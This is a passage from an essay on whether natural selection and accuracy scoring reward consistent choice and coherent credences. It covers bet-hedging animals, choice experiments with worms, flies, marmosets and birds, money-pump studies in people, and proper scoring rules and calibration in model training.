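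An animal can expect an average of 2.25 offspring in the valley and only 0.75 on the ridge. But a lineage whose members always nest in the valley dies out in the first wet year. Suppose instead that the members of a lineage inherit a tendency to nest in the valley with probability *f*. In a large lineage, a fraction *f* of them will do so, and the lineage will multiply by 3*f* in a dry year and by 3(1 − *f*) in a wet one. Because growth multiplies from year to year, we can find the long-run rate by averaging its logarithm:

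0.75 ln(3*f*) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − *f*)).

The slope of this expression is 0.75/*f* − 0.25/(1 − *f*), which is zero at *f* = 0.75. The lineage therefore grows fastest if its members nest in the valley 75% of the time.

| Fraction in the valley | Multiplies in a dry year by | Multiplies in a wet year by | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −15% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 71% |
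| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Dies out |

Brennan and Lo simulated lineages with these five fractions, starting each with 10 members. The one that always chose the valley had almost 16 million members after 13 generations and none after 14. After 25 generations, the lineage with *f* = 0.75 had about 174 million members and the one with *f* = 0.9 had about 7 million.

The lineage that always chooses the valley has the largest expected size, about 3,300 times its starting size after ten years, compared with about 540 times for the lineage with *f* = 0.75. But that expected size comes entirely from the 6% chance that all ten years are dry.

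The result would be different if each nest succeeded or failed independently, for example if a predator might find one nest and miss the next. In a large lineage, about three quarters of the valley nests would then succeed every year, and the lineage would grow fastest by always nesting in the valley. Each animal's odds are the same in both cases, but selection favours different behaviour.

Probability matching means choosing each option as often as it is the right one, and psychologists have observed it in people and other animals. It is optimal here because a nest in the wrong place produces no offspring. If such a nest produced half an offspring on average, the best fraction of nests in the valley would be 0.85, and if it produced one offspring, the lineage should always use the valley. Brennan and Lo find that exact matching is best only for particular combinations of payoffs, while some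 randomness is best for many more.

The growth rate can also be written as

ln 3 + [0.75 ln *f* + 0.25 ln(1 − *f*)].

The part in brackets is the expected logarithmic score (a common measure of accuracy) of a forecaster who puts the chance of a dry year at *f*. The lineage grows fastest when its split between the two sites matches the true probabilities, even if no animal has any beliefs about the weather. Selection makes the split accurate as a forecast, but the two fractions would add up to 1, as coherent credences do, even without selection, because every animal nests at one site or the other.

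### One ranking behind the choices

Veit writes in *Rationality and Intransitivity* that biologists have shown that animals can violate transitivity rationally. Huneman and Martens think most of these violations are only apparent. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. He then also offers you cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. Adding an option has reversed your choice between the other two, but you haven't been inconsistent, because you learned something about your host from the offer. Tea with a cocaine user is a different outcome from tea with a respectable acquaintance, even though you would choose either by saying yes to tea.

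Similarly, eating C when B will be available afterwards is a different outcome from eating C when nothing will be. If we list outcomes for the whole 20 units of time, they have a single order:

1. C, then B twice: 34
2. B four times: 32
3. A: 20
4. C, then nothing: 18

The animal always chooses the highest-ranked outcome available, so its preferences between outcomes are transitive. We can treat the animal in winter the same way if we rank its plans for both days by their chance of survival.

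The outcomes may also need to include the animal's state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that an option's value depends on both its properties and the animal's state. For example, an animal that prefers food when hungry and water when thirsty can have the single consistent aim of staying alive.

This also explains why a trader couldn't use the cycle as a money pump. If the animal knows what will be available, it accepts a swap only if it will end up with more food, so no series of swaps can take it back to where it started. The trader could still deceive it by showing it all three foods, waiting for it to choose C, and then taking B away. The animal would get 18 units of energy instead of the 20 it could have had from A. But it would lose those 2 units because of a false belief, and an animal with consistent preferences can be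 deceived in the same way.

### Where redescription runs into trouble

Shared risk is harder to deal with. Huneman and Martens discuss an example by the philosopher Samir Okasha in which one option always provides 5 units of energy and another provides either 9 or 1, with equal probability. Both average 5. Suppose that each unit becomes one offspring and that all the animals that take the risky option have the same luck. Their lineage then multiplies by 9 in good years and 1 in bad ones, which is equivalent to √(9 × 1) = 3 a year, while the cautious lineage multiplies by 5. (Huneman and Martens give 2.25 and 6.25, which are not the geometric means, but the order is the same.)

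An animal that maximised its expected number of offspring would be indifferent between these options. But Huneman and Martens point out that we can treat the animal as maximising the expected logarithm of that number. The cautious option then scores ln 5 = 1.61 and the risky one (ln 9 + ln 1)/2 = 1.10. This objective is consistent and requires the animal to consider only its own offspring.

The same approach doesn't work for the nesting animals. A nest produces either 3 offspring or none, and a valley nest is more likely to produce 3. However much an animal values 3 offspring over none, it should always choose the valley. To explain the mixture, we have to average over all the lineage's nests in a given year before taking the logarithm, so what one nest adds depends on where the animal's relatives have nested. Huneman and Martens make the general point that when risks are partly shared and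 partly individual, the quantity that selection maximises doesn't have the form of an expected utility for the individual. The nesting animals face such risks, because they share the weather but each picks its site at random.

Grafen and Curry, whom Huneman and Martens discuss, proposed dividing an animal's number of offspring by the population average. Suppose three quarters of the population nest in the valley. The average number of offspring is then 2.25 in a dry year and 0.75 in a wet one. A valley nest has an expected relative fitness of 0.75 × 3/2.25 = 1, and a ridge nest has 0.25 × 3/0.75 = 1. The ridge is as good as the valley because its nests succeed in years when few others do.

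This makes both choices reasonable, but doesn't explain why an animal should choose the valley three times out of four, since any other mixture would be just as good for it. The values also depend on what the other animals do. If 90% of them nested in the valley, a ridge nest would be worth 2.5 and a valley nest about 0.83. An animal pursuing this objective would need to know how the whole population was behaving, and Okasha thinks it very unlikely that animals can adjust to that. Huneman and Martens conclude that we shouldn't assume individuals in such cases are maximising fitness.

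An inherited tendency to choose at random would produce the same behaviour without any such knowledge. Huneman and Martens argue that a related objection treats natural selection as the rational agent, when the question is whether each organism is one. This is fair, but it means that redescription has only partly succeeded. Long-run growth is a single consistent objective that explains how the lineage's members behave, but none of them needs to have that objective.

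The way animals make decisions may also make their choices inconsistent. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues used a computational model in which random noise in the brain disturbs the process of choosing. They found that intransitive choices could then be more accurate and earn more. Describing the options more fully wouldn't obviously remove these violations, because they come from how the agent compares the options, not from what will happen afterwards. The agent's method may be the best one available, but its choices are still intransitive, like those of the car buyer in the first section. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, say that selection favours rules according to the reproductive success they produce, so some bad decisions may be side effects of a good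 rule.

### What transitivity still rules out

If we can describe outcomes in any way we like, every set of choices fits some ranking, so nobody can violate transitivity. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. We could say that she ranks "tea instead of coffee" above "coffee instead of tea", and describe the other two preferences in the same way. That gives six different outcomes, so there is no cycle.

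Transitivity rules out some patterns of choice only if something other than the choices themselves determines which outcomes count as different. In the feeding models, outcomes differ in how much food the animal gets or how likely it is to survive, so we can work out what it should do in new situations. Suppose the animal in winter can choose between the thicket and the shore, but knows that the shore will be out of reach on the second day. Its chance of survival is then only 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% if it starts in the thicket, but 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 87.3% if it starts on the shore, so it should switch to the shore. If real animals in this position kept choosing the thicket, insurance could not explain it.

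Without such tests, biologists can too easily explain away any odd choice. Huneman and Martens raise this problem for the idea that irrational choices are by-products of rules that work well in most environments, because a biologist can always imagine environments in which such a rule would work well. A biologist can also always imagine future options that would make a choice optimal. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends using departures from optimal behaviour to improve models of what is optimal. That is reasonable if the improved model also predicts choices it wasn't designed to explain.

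A model in which an odd choice is optimal may still not explain why animals make that choice. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, examined a mechanism that McNamara, Trimmer and Houston proposed in 2012 to explain some systematic departures from rational choice. They found a simpler mechanism, based on limited computing power, that did better in the same environment. They argue that anyone who thinks selection has favoured the more complicated behaviour must show that it has some advantage over such simple strategies.

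## How consistent are the choices of animals and people?

Models can show that choices that look inconsistent are sometimes optimal, but they can't show how often real animals make such choices or what the animals lose by them. The most informative case is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that eats bacteria and has only 302 neurons. Its choices between two foods pass an economic test of consistency, but some of its choices between odours form a cycle.

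### Two foods at different prices

Economists can check whether someone's purchases fit a single ranking without knowing what the ranking is. Suppose a shopper spends $8 on fruit on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 each and oranges cost $2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped.

| | Price on Monday | Price on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples and 3 oranges (bought on Monday) | $8 | $7 |
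| 3 apples and 2 oranges (bought on Tuesday) | $7 | $8 |

On each day she could have bought the other basket and had $1 left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, Monday's purchase means she prefers the first basket and Tuesday's means she prefers the second, so no ranking fits both purchases.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out this pattern and longer versions of it. When a shopper buys a basket, we infer that she ranks it at least as high as any other she could have afforded. If a chain of these comparisons ranks basket X at least as high as basket Y, she must never buy Y when X would have cost less. Her purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some ranking in which more is better could have produced them.

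In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) adapted the test for worms. They used suction to hold each worm at the border between two streams of bacteria, leaving its head free to swing between them. Worms grow somewhat faster on the bacteria in one of the streams. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and the researchers used electrodes to count these gulps for 12 minutes. Gulps took the place of money, because a worm can't gulp in both streams at once. Doubling the density of a food was equivalent to halving its price in money, since the worm then needed half as many gulps to get the same amount.

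The experiment tested 203 worms across seven combinations of food densities. About half the worms had eaten both foods before. The worms generally preferred the better food, but took most of their gulps from the poorer one when the better one was dilute enough. Their average choices never violated the axiom.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each worm faced only one combination of densities, so the result describes the average worm, not the consistency of any individual. The test was also easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would have passed it 87% of the time. On a standard set of 11 combinations, random choice would pass only 6% of the time, and they estimated that real worms would pass at least 98% of the time. But they predicted the real worms' choices from a curve fitted to the seven combinations they had tested, rather than observing them.

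They also proved that an animal choosing between two foods never violates the axiom if it never gives a food a smaller share of its gulps when that food becomes relatively denser. The shopper could follow the same simple rule by always spending half her money on each fruit. She would buy four apples and two oranges on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, and she could not have afforded the other basket on either day. The worms gulped at about the same rate in both streams, and the main difference was how long they kept their heads in each. A worm that bends its head further towards whichever side smells better could therefore make consistent choices without storing a ranking of foods.

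It isn't clear what the worms were maximising. A worm maximising its total food intake would have fed only from the denser stream, and one maximising its intake of the better food would have ignored the poorer food. Growth doesn't explain the mixture either, because worms grow at 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the poorer, too small a difference to make the thinner stream worth choosing at any of the unequal densities tested. Katzen and colleagues conclude that the worms were probably not maximising fitness, at least as far as food intake goes. The worms may benefit from variety or from sampling both sides, or they may be unable to stop swinging their heads.

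### Odours that interfere with each other

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) tested the same species with odours and salts that attract it. The researchers put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, placed two options around the edge, and counted how many worms went to each. They compared all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were different doses of seven substances and a neutral liquid.

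In more than 85% of pairs, most worms went to the option that had attracted them more strongly when each option was paired with the neutral liquid. The 28 options form 3,276 sets of three, but the data allowed only 351 to be classified with confidence. Of the 243 that involved three different substances, about 3% were full cycles. The share rises to roughly 10–15% if it includes weaker violations, in which the order is consistent but the strengths of the preferences are not. Iwanir and colleagues warn that these percentages depend heavily on the substances they chose.

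In the clearest cycle, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. For example, if a third of the worms ranked three odours A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, two thirds would choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. To check for this, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now chose diacetyl, so they were probably not a separate group with a stable ranking.

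The worms also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When the third option was the neutral liquid, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. This ratio reversed when the third option was trimethylthiazole, although only around 10% of the worms went to trimethylthiazole.

Both violations seem to arise because one odour changes the worm's response to another. A moderate background of diacetyl turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, but a background of trimethylthiazole did not reduce their attraction to diacetyl. Much of this happens in a single pair of sensory neurons, called AWA, which respond to both odours:

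1. When trimethylthiazole is present alone, it activates AWA strongly and the worm approaches. Other neurons produce a weak tendency to avoid it, which AWA normally outweighs.
2. When diacetyl is also present, it binds to its own receptor on AWA, and AWA responds less to trimethylthiazole.
3. The tendency to avoid trimethylthiazole then wins, and the worm moves away.

Experiments with mutants support this account. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl. Worms that lacked only the diacetyl receptor approached trimethylthiazole whether or not diacetyl was present. The switch between isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl probably has a similar cause, since trimethylthiazole weakens the worms' attraction to isoamyl alcohol but not to diacetyl.

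These results don't contradict the feeding experiment, which offered the worms only two foods and so could not test whether adding a third would change their choice between the first two.

Nobody has measured whether the cycle harms worms in nature, but there are reasons to think it does them little harm. Bacteria release some of these odours, but in blends, and the concentrations in the dishes may differ from natural ones. Attraction to a single odour also doesn't reliably predict which food a worm will choose. Katzen and colleagues found that worms preferred the better of two foods even though the poorer one gave off more of the known attractants. The whole cycle would harm a worm only if it met the three odours in successive pairs, with nothing else to guide it. One part of the cycle could do harm more easily, for example if a worm turned away from good bacteria because others nearby smelled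 of diacetyl. But if that combination of odours usually comes from harmful bacteria, turning away is the right response.

### Mates, meals and hunger

The evidence that connects consistent choice most directly to reproduction comes from fruit flies. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave each male two females from different inbred lines and recorded which one he mated with. They tested all 45 pairings of ten lines, with at least ten males per pairing. If coin tosses had decided every pairing, about 75% of the 120 possible sets of three lines would have been transitive. The actual figure was 95% for one strain of males, 95% in a repeat of that experiment, and 99% for a second strain. It stayed at 97% or above when the males couldn't see the females or couldn't detect some of their chemical signals.

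Each male chose only once, so these figures again describe a population. Arbuthnott and colleagues argue that individuals probably have the same order, because two unrelated strains made similar choices.

The link between this order and the number of offspring is less certain. The lines that males mated with more often also tended to produce more offspring, but only if we leave out one unpopular but very productive line. Some females were also quicker to accept a male than others, so the order may partly reflect the females' behaviour. After the researchers corrected for this, 88% of the sets were still transitive, but the corrected preferences did not correlate with the number of offspring. In most tests with decapitated females, which could not respond, males still spent more time near the more popular type, so the order isn't due to female behaviour alone. The experiment shows a consistent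 order of mating and suggests that males may benefit from it. It can't show that they benefit from the consistency itself, because there were no inconsistent males to compare them with.

Marmosets choose more consistently when they are hungry. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pair of five foods, twice in each of three feeding conditions. The share of three-food sets in which the choices formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, was 15.8% when the monkeys were sated, 15.4% in an intermediate condition and 5.4% when they were hungry. Random choice would give 25%.

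Each monkey seemed to like much the same foods in all three conditions, so hunger apparently made it follow its existing ranking more reliably. That makes sense if a poor choice matters less to an animal with a full stomach. Yamada also suggests that well-fed monkeys may be exploring. With only two choices per pair, though, a monkey that likes three foods about equally will sometimes produce a cycle by chance, and such cycles are weak evidence about its underlying preferences. Six animals are also too few for a precise estimate of the effect.

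A change in hunger that the experimenter doesn't notice can also make an animal's choices look inconsistent. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik tested this with starlings in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. During training they also had a third, inferior option, called a decoy. One of the two decoys used in the experiment provided more food over a session than the other.

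In one group of six birds, the researchers let this difference in food build up. The birds seemed to favour the larger meal more strongly when they trained with the poorer decoy, and in some comparisons their choices violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a second group of six, the researchers gave extra food to make up the difference and found no violations. When they removed the decoys and varied only the amount of extra food, the birds' preferences shifted in the same way as in the first group. The second group may have been too small to reveal a modest effect of the decoys themselves, but the experiment with no decoys shows that a difference in food intake is enough to change the birds' choices.

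The same problem may affect earlier experiments. In a study of grey jays, birds from two training conditions made different choices in the same final test, which seemed irrational. But one group had collected about 62 raisins during training and the other about 25, and the birds with fewer raisins took more risk to get a large reward, as hungrier animals might sensibly do.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that differences in state explain every violation. Such differences are unlikely to explain the worms' cycle, because all the worms went without food for about the same time before the test and had none during it.

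The time between trials can affect an animal's choices, as hunger can. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, offered twelve capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food with a much less preferred item added. As a group, the monkeys preferred the combination, which provides more to eat. But eight of the twelve had no clear preference when trials were 10 seconds apart, and five had none when trials were 30 seconds apart. A monkey may lose something by taking the less preferred item if it is still chewing it when the next favourite arrives, so its indifference need not be a mistake.

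### Does inconsistency cost people anything?

People can understand a money pump, so they may be able to avoid one that would trap another animal. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that people fail to learn when it does. They think we should judge decisions by how well they work in a particular environment, and that coherence matters only where it helps. They searched the literature on intransitive preferences and found 107 articles about money pumps or Dutch books. None described a real person being repeatedly exploited through a cycle of three or more options.

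Gigerenzer, Nathan Berg and Guido Biele surveyed economists about a blood test for prostate cancer and checked whether each economist's answers were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule. The economists with inconsistent beliefs were no less accurate than those with consistent ones.

For example, suppose one respondent thinks that 3% of men have the disease, that the test detects 80% of cases, and that 12% of all men test positive. To be consistent, he must say that 0.03 × 0.8/0.12 = 20% of the men who test positive have it. Another respondent agrees that the test detects 80% of cases, but thinks that 30% of men have the disease and 40% test positive, and concludes that 60% of those who test positive have it. Both respondents are consistent, but their answers can't both be close to the truth. A third respondent who knows roughly the right figures and makes a small mistake in combining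 them could be more accurate than either.

The survey therefore gives good reason not to use consistency as a substitute for accuracy. But it covered only one medical question and one profession. It also compared different people, so it doesn't show whether economists would become more accurate by noticing and correcting their own inconsistencies.

The literature search has a different weakness, because researchers have rarely looked for losses from incoherence. Arkes and colleagues also searched for studies of preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether people lost anything through these reversals. With so few tests, the lack of evidence that incoherence causes losses is weak evidence that it is harmless. Many losses from inconsistency would also look nothing like a money pump. Someone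 who insures cheap appliances but not his house may lose a great deal without making a series of trades that a researcher would recognise.

### What happens when someone exploits the inconsistency

The four studies that did test for a cost show that people can change quickly. A typical experiment uses two gambles with almost the same expected value:

- **Likely win:** a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, worth $3.86 on average.
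- **Large win:** an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50, worth $3.85 on average.

Many people would rather play the gamble with the likely win but put a higher price on the one with the large win. Suppose a woman prices the likely win at $3 and the large win at $5. A trader sells her the large win for $5, lets her swap it for the likely win, which she prefers, and then buys the likely win from her for $3. She has no gamble left and is $2 poorer. This assumes she will both buy and sell at the prices she names, but someone who would sell for no less than $5 might not pay $5 to buy.

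Chu and Chu (1990) put people through trades of this kind. According to Arkes and colleagues, reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit on the number of trades. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5% after nine. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 people after three rounds. In the remaining experiment, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), people reversed their preferences as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39% less on average.

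Arkes and colleagues cite these results in support of their view because people soon learned to avoid the losses. But the results also count against treating incoherence as harmless. People lost money by it, and most stopped being inconsistent in this way once a trader took advantage of them. The speed of learning suggests that people aren't doomed to be money pumps, but the losses that prompted it are more relevant to whether incoherence can lower an agent's score.

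Experience without such losses has less reliable effects. In some auction experiments, reversals became much rarer over several rounds. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money, and Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience removed the usual reversal and made the opposite one more common. Real money alone may not make people consistent if they can't see which part of their losses comes from inconsistency.

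We can't apply these results directly to evolution. The people in the experiments saw each loss soon after the choices that caused it, and could work out what had gone wrong. Natural selection responds only to losses that affect the number of offspring, and of the animal experiments described here, only the fly experiment counted offspring. The marmosets became more consistent when food mattered more to them, but hunger makes every bad choice more harmful, whether or not it is part of a cycle.

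A more direct test may be possible with worms. Worms that lack the diacetyl receptor don't turn away from trimethylthiazole when diacetyl is present. Researchers could keep both these and normal worms among patches of good and poor bacteria that give off the two odours, and count the offspring of each type. Worms without the receptor are also worse at smelling diacetyl, so researchers would have to separate that effect from the effect of the reversal, for example by also comparing the two types where only diacetyl is present.

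## Does scoring predictions for accuracy reward coherence?

When a forecaster is scored on each prediction and her credences are incoherent, some coherent set of credences would score better whatever happens. This is true of the scoring methods that statisticians recommend and that AI developers usually use to train models on prediction. An animal with inconsistent preferences, by contrast, loses nothing unless it meets a situation that exposes them. The link between accuracy and coherence is therefore much stronger here than in the biological cases, but it doesn't guarantee that training will make a model coherent.

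### Penalties that reward honest credences

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the credence she states and on what then happens. If she states a credence of *x* in rain, the two best-known rules give these penalties:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Brier rule | (1 − *x*)² | *x*² |
| Logarithmic rule | −ln *x* | −ln(1 − *x*) |

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating her real credence. If her credence is *p* and she states *x*, her expected penalty is *p* times the penalty if it rains plus (1 − *p*) times the penalty if it doesn't, which is lowest when *x* = *p*. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.6. Under the Brier rule, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 0.6 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65.

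Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated credence in rain, *x*, and the truth, which is 1 − *x* if it rains and *x* if it doesn't. The same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 if she is honest but 0.47 if she says 0.65, and she would do best by claiming to be certain of rain.

A penalty equal to the absolute distance between credence and truth can favour incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three equally matched runners will win a race. A forecaster who gives each runner a credence of 1/3 gets a total penalty of 4/3 whoever wins. A forecaster who gives each a credence of 0 is incoherent but gets a penalty of only 1. The Brier rule reverses the order, giving the coherent forecaster a penalty of 2/3 and the incoherent one a penalty of 1.

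### Why some coherent forecast always does better

Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives credences for a finite list of propositions. Her total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each proposition under a proper rule. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a credence never makes the penalty jump. They prove two things:

1. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a lower total penalty however the world turns out.
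2. If a set of credences is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every case.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti began this line of work with the Brier rule. He defined coherence both by bets and by penalties, and *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the two definitions are equivalent. Both definitions also cover conditional credences, such as a credence that a match will be cancelled if it rains. These count towards the penalty only if the condition holds. In 1982 Dennis Lindley extended de Finetti's result to many other rules, but his version requires a transformation of the forecaster's credences to be coherent, not the credences themselves. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that results of this kind give a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on betting.

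The forecaster in the first section had credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Here are her Brier penalties and those of three coherent forecasters.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 (incoherent) | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The pair 0.85 and 0.15 does better than hers whether or not it rains, though only by 0.005. The other two coherent pairs don't do better in both cases, and the last does far worse if it rains. Even keeping 0.9 and lowering 0.2 to 0.1, the obvious correction, makes her penalty larger if it stays dry. To be sure of doing better, she needs a coherent pair with a credence in rain between about 0.842 and 0.851.

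The proof is easiest to see on a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The truth is the point (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry. The coherent pairs of credences form the straight line between these points, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for the actual outcome.

1. Draw a perpendicular from (0.9, 0.2) to the line. It meets the line at (0.85, 0.15).
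2. The forecast, this meeting point and either of the two possible truths form a right-angled triangle.
3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the forecast to the truth is the squared distance from the meeting point to the truth plus 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

With more propositions, the coherent sets fill a flat-sided shape whose corners are the possible truths. The nearest coherent point may then lie on an edge, where the angle can be more than 90 degrees, and a wider angle increases the gain from moving to that point.

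For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a quantity called a Bregman divergence. Let *s*(1, *x*) and *s*(0, *x*) be the penalties for a credence of *x* in a truth and in a falsehood, and let

φ(*x*) = −*x* *s*(1, *x*) − (1 − *x*) *s*(0, *x*).

The divergence of a credence *x* from a value *y* is φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*). For the Brier rule, φ(*x*) is *x*² − *x* and the divergence is (*y* − *x*)². The rest of the argument is the same for other rules, but the nearest coherent point can be different. Under the logarithmic rule it is about 0.857 and 0.143, and the forecaster would gain about 0.02 by adopting those credences.

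The other half of the theorem follows from the definition of a proper rule. When a forecaster with coherent credences uses them to calculate expected penalties, her own set always has a lower one than any rival set. A rival that did at least as well in every case would have an expected penalty no higher than hers, so no such rival exists.

### How large the penalty for incoherence is

If a forecaster's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 + *d*, moving to the nearest coherent pair improves the Brier score by *d*²/2. A bookmaker who sells the forecaster a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if it happens, priced at the forecaster's credence, makes *d* dollars. When *d* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bookmaker's profit falls from ten cents to one, but the Brier gain falls from 0.005 to 0.00005. Scoring for accuracy therefore strongly rewards correcting large inconsistencies but barely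 rewards correcting small ones.

Larger inconsistencies can matter more. The reader in the first section was more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Suppose the reader's credence is 0.95 for more than six and 0.55 for more than five, the numbers Predd and colleagues use in a similar case. If the reader changed both to 0.75, the penalty would fall by at least 0.08, however many novels Eliot wrote.

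How much accuracy scoring rewards coherence also depends on the scoring rule. The punter who gave each of a hundred equal runners a 0.02 chance has a Brier penalty of 1.00. Giving each runner a 0.01 chance instead would lower it to 0.99, an improvement of 1%, even though his original credences let a bookmaker take half of his $2. Under the logarithmic rule, the same change would lower his penalty from 5.91 to 5.60, or by about 5%.

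Whether the punter or the rain forecaster is more incoherent depends on the measure. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divide an agent's guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, and consider several ways of measuring that size. The forecaster loses $0.10 on two tickets that each pay $1, and the punter loses $1 on a hundred of them. Dividing by the total the tickets could pay gives 0.05 for the forecaster and 0.01 for the punter. Dividing by the largest single ticket gives 0.1 for the forecaster and 1 for the punter. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) instead uses loss functions to measure how far credences are from the nearest coherent set. Under the Brier rule, that distance is 0.005 for the forecaster and 0.01 for the punter. A training process can respond only to incoherence that affects its own loss, and other measures may rank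 the same inconsistencies differently.

### What training adds to the theorem

The theorem compares complete sets of credences about the same situation, so it applies to a model in training only if the training program scores related credences together. Otherwise, training can reward incoherence.

Suppose a model sees only the wording of a question, not the date. In the training data, "Will it rain?" is asked mostly in winter, and it rains on 70% of the days asked about. "Will it stay dry?" is asked mostly in summer, and it stays dry on 80% of those days. Under any proper scoring rule, the best answers are 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 1.5. Coherent answers must add up to 1, and giving the best such pair, 0.45 and 0.55, would raise the average Brier penalty on each question by 0.25² = 0.0625.

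A user who asks the model both questions about the same day will get answers that can't both be right, even though each is correct for the questions in the training data. One could say that this isn't a real inconsistency, because the model can infer something about the season from the wording, just as a guest can infer something about his host from an offer of cocaine. If training had included both questions every day, the theorem would apply and some coherent pair of answers would have had a lower loss.

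The model also needs enough capacity to give the better answers. A small model may use the same parameters for many questions, so it may be unable to correct one pair of credences without making others worse. Even if better parameters exist, gradient descent may not find them, because a possible gain of 0.005 on a rare pair of questions may have little effect on the parameter updates.

### When training produces calibration

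Researchers know more about when training produces calibration, which means that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration, though many people believe it does. The true probabilities have the lowest expected loss and are calibrated, but real models often can't represent them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model with the lowest expected loss in a limited family can be badly calibrated.

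We can put their example in medical terms. Half of a group of patients are healthy, and their readings on a blood test are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are ill, with readings spread evenly between −1 and 3. A reading below −1 therefore means the patient is certainly healthy, one above 1 certainly ill, and one in between 50% likely to be ill. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, has to fit a single S-shaped curve to these data. The curve with the lowest logarithmic loss gives a probability of illness of about 0.8 for readings near 1, although the true chance is 0.5 just below 1 and illness is certain just above it. A model that gave every patient a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

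Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its loss, a condition that logistic regression fails. Suppose events given a probability of 80% happen only 60% of the time. Replacing every 80% with 60% would lower the average Brier penalty on those cases by 0.2² = 0.04. For nearly calibrated models, they prove a version that allows only smooth relabellings. If the best of these would lower the average Brier penalty by *g*, a common measure of calibration error is at most √*g*. For example, if *g* is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01.

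A large neural network could carry out a relabelling of this kind with a few extra layers, so a network trained until no easy improvements remain should be close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, not a proof. It is consistent with the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small training sets so closely that low training loss no longer meant low loss on new images.

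A calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent every day. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster answers "Will it rain?" from the long-run average, so he always says 0.3. He answers "Will it stay dry?" using a barometer, and says 0.9 on half of the days and 0.5 on the rest. If the barometer is reliable, all these forecasts are calibrated. But his two credences add up to either 1.2 or 0.8, and coherence requires them to add up to 1. Replacing 0.3 with another number wouldn't improve his rain forecasts, because he would still give the same forecast every day. He could improve them by comparing his two answers for the same day, but calibration doesn't require that comparison.

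### Coherent about text, not about the world

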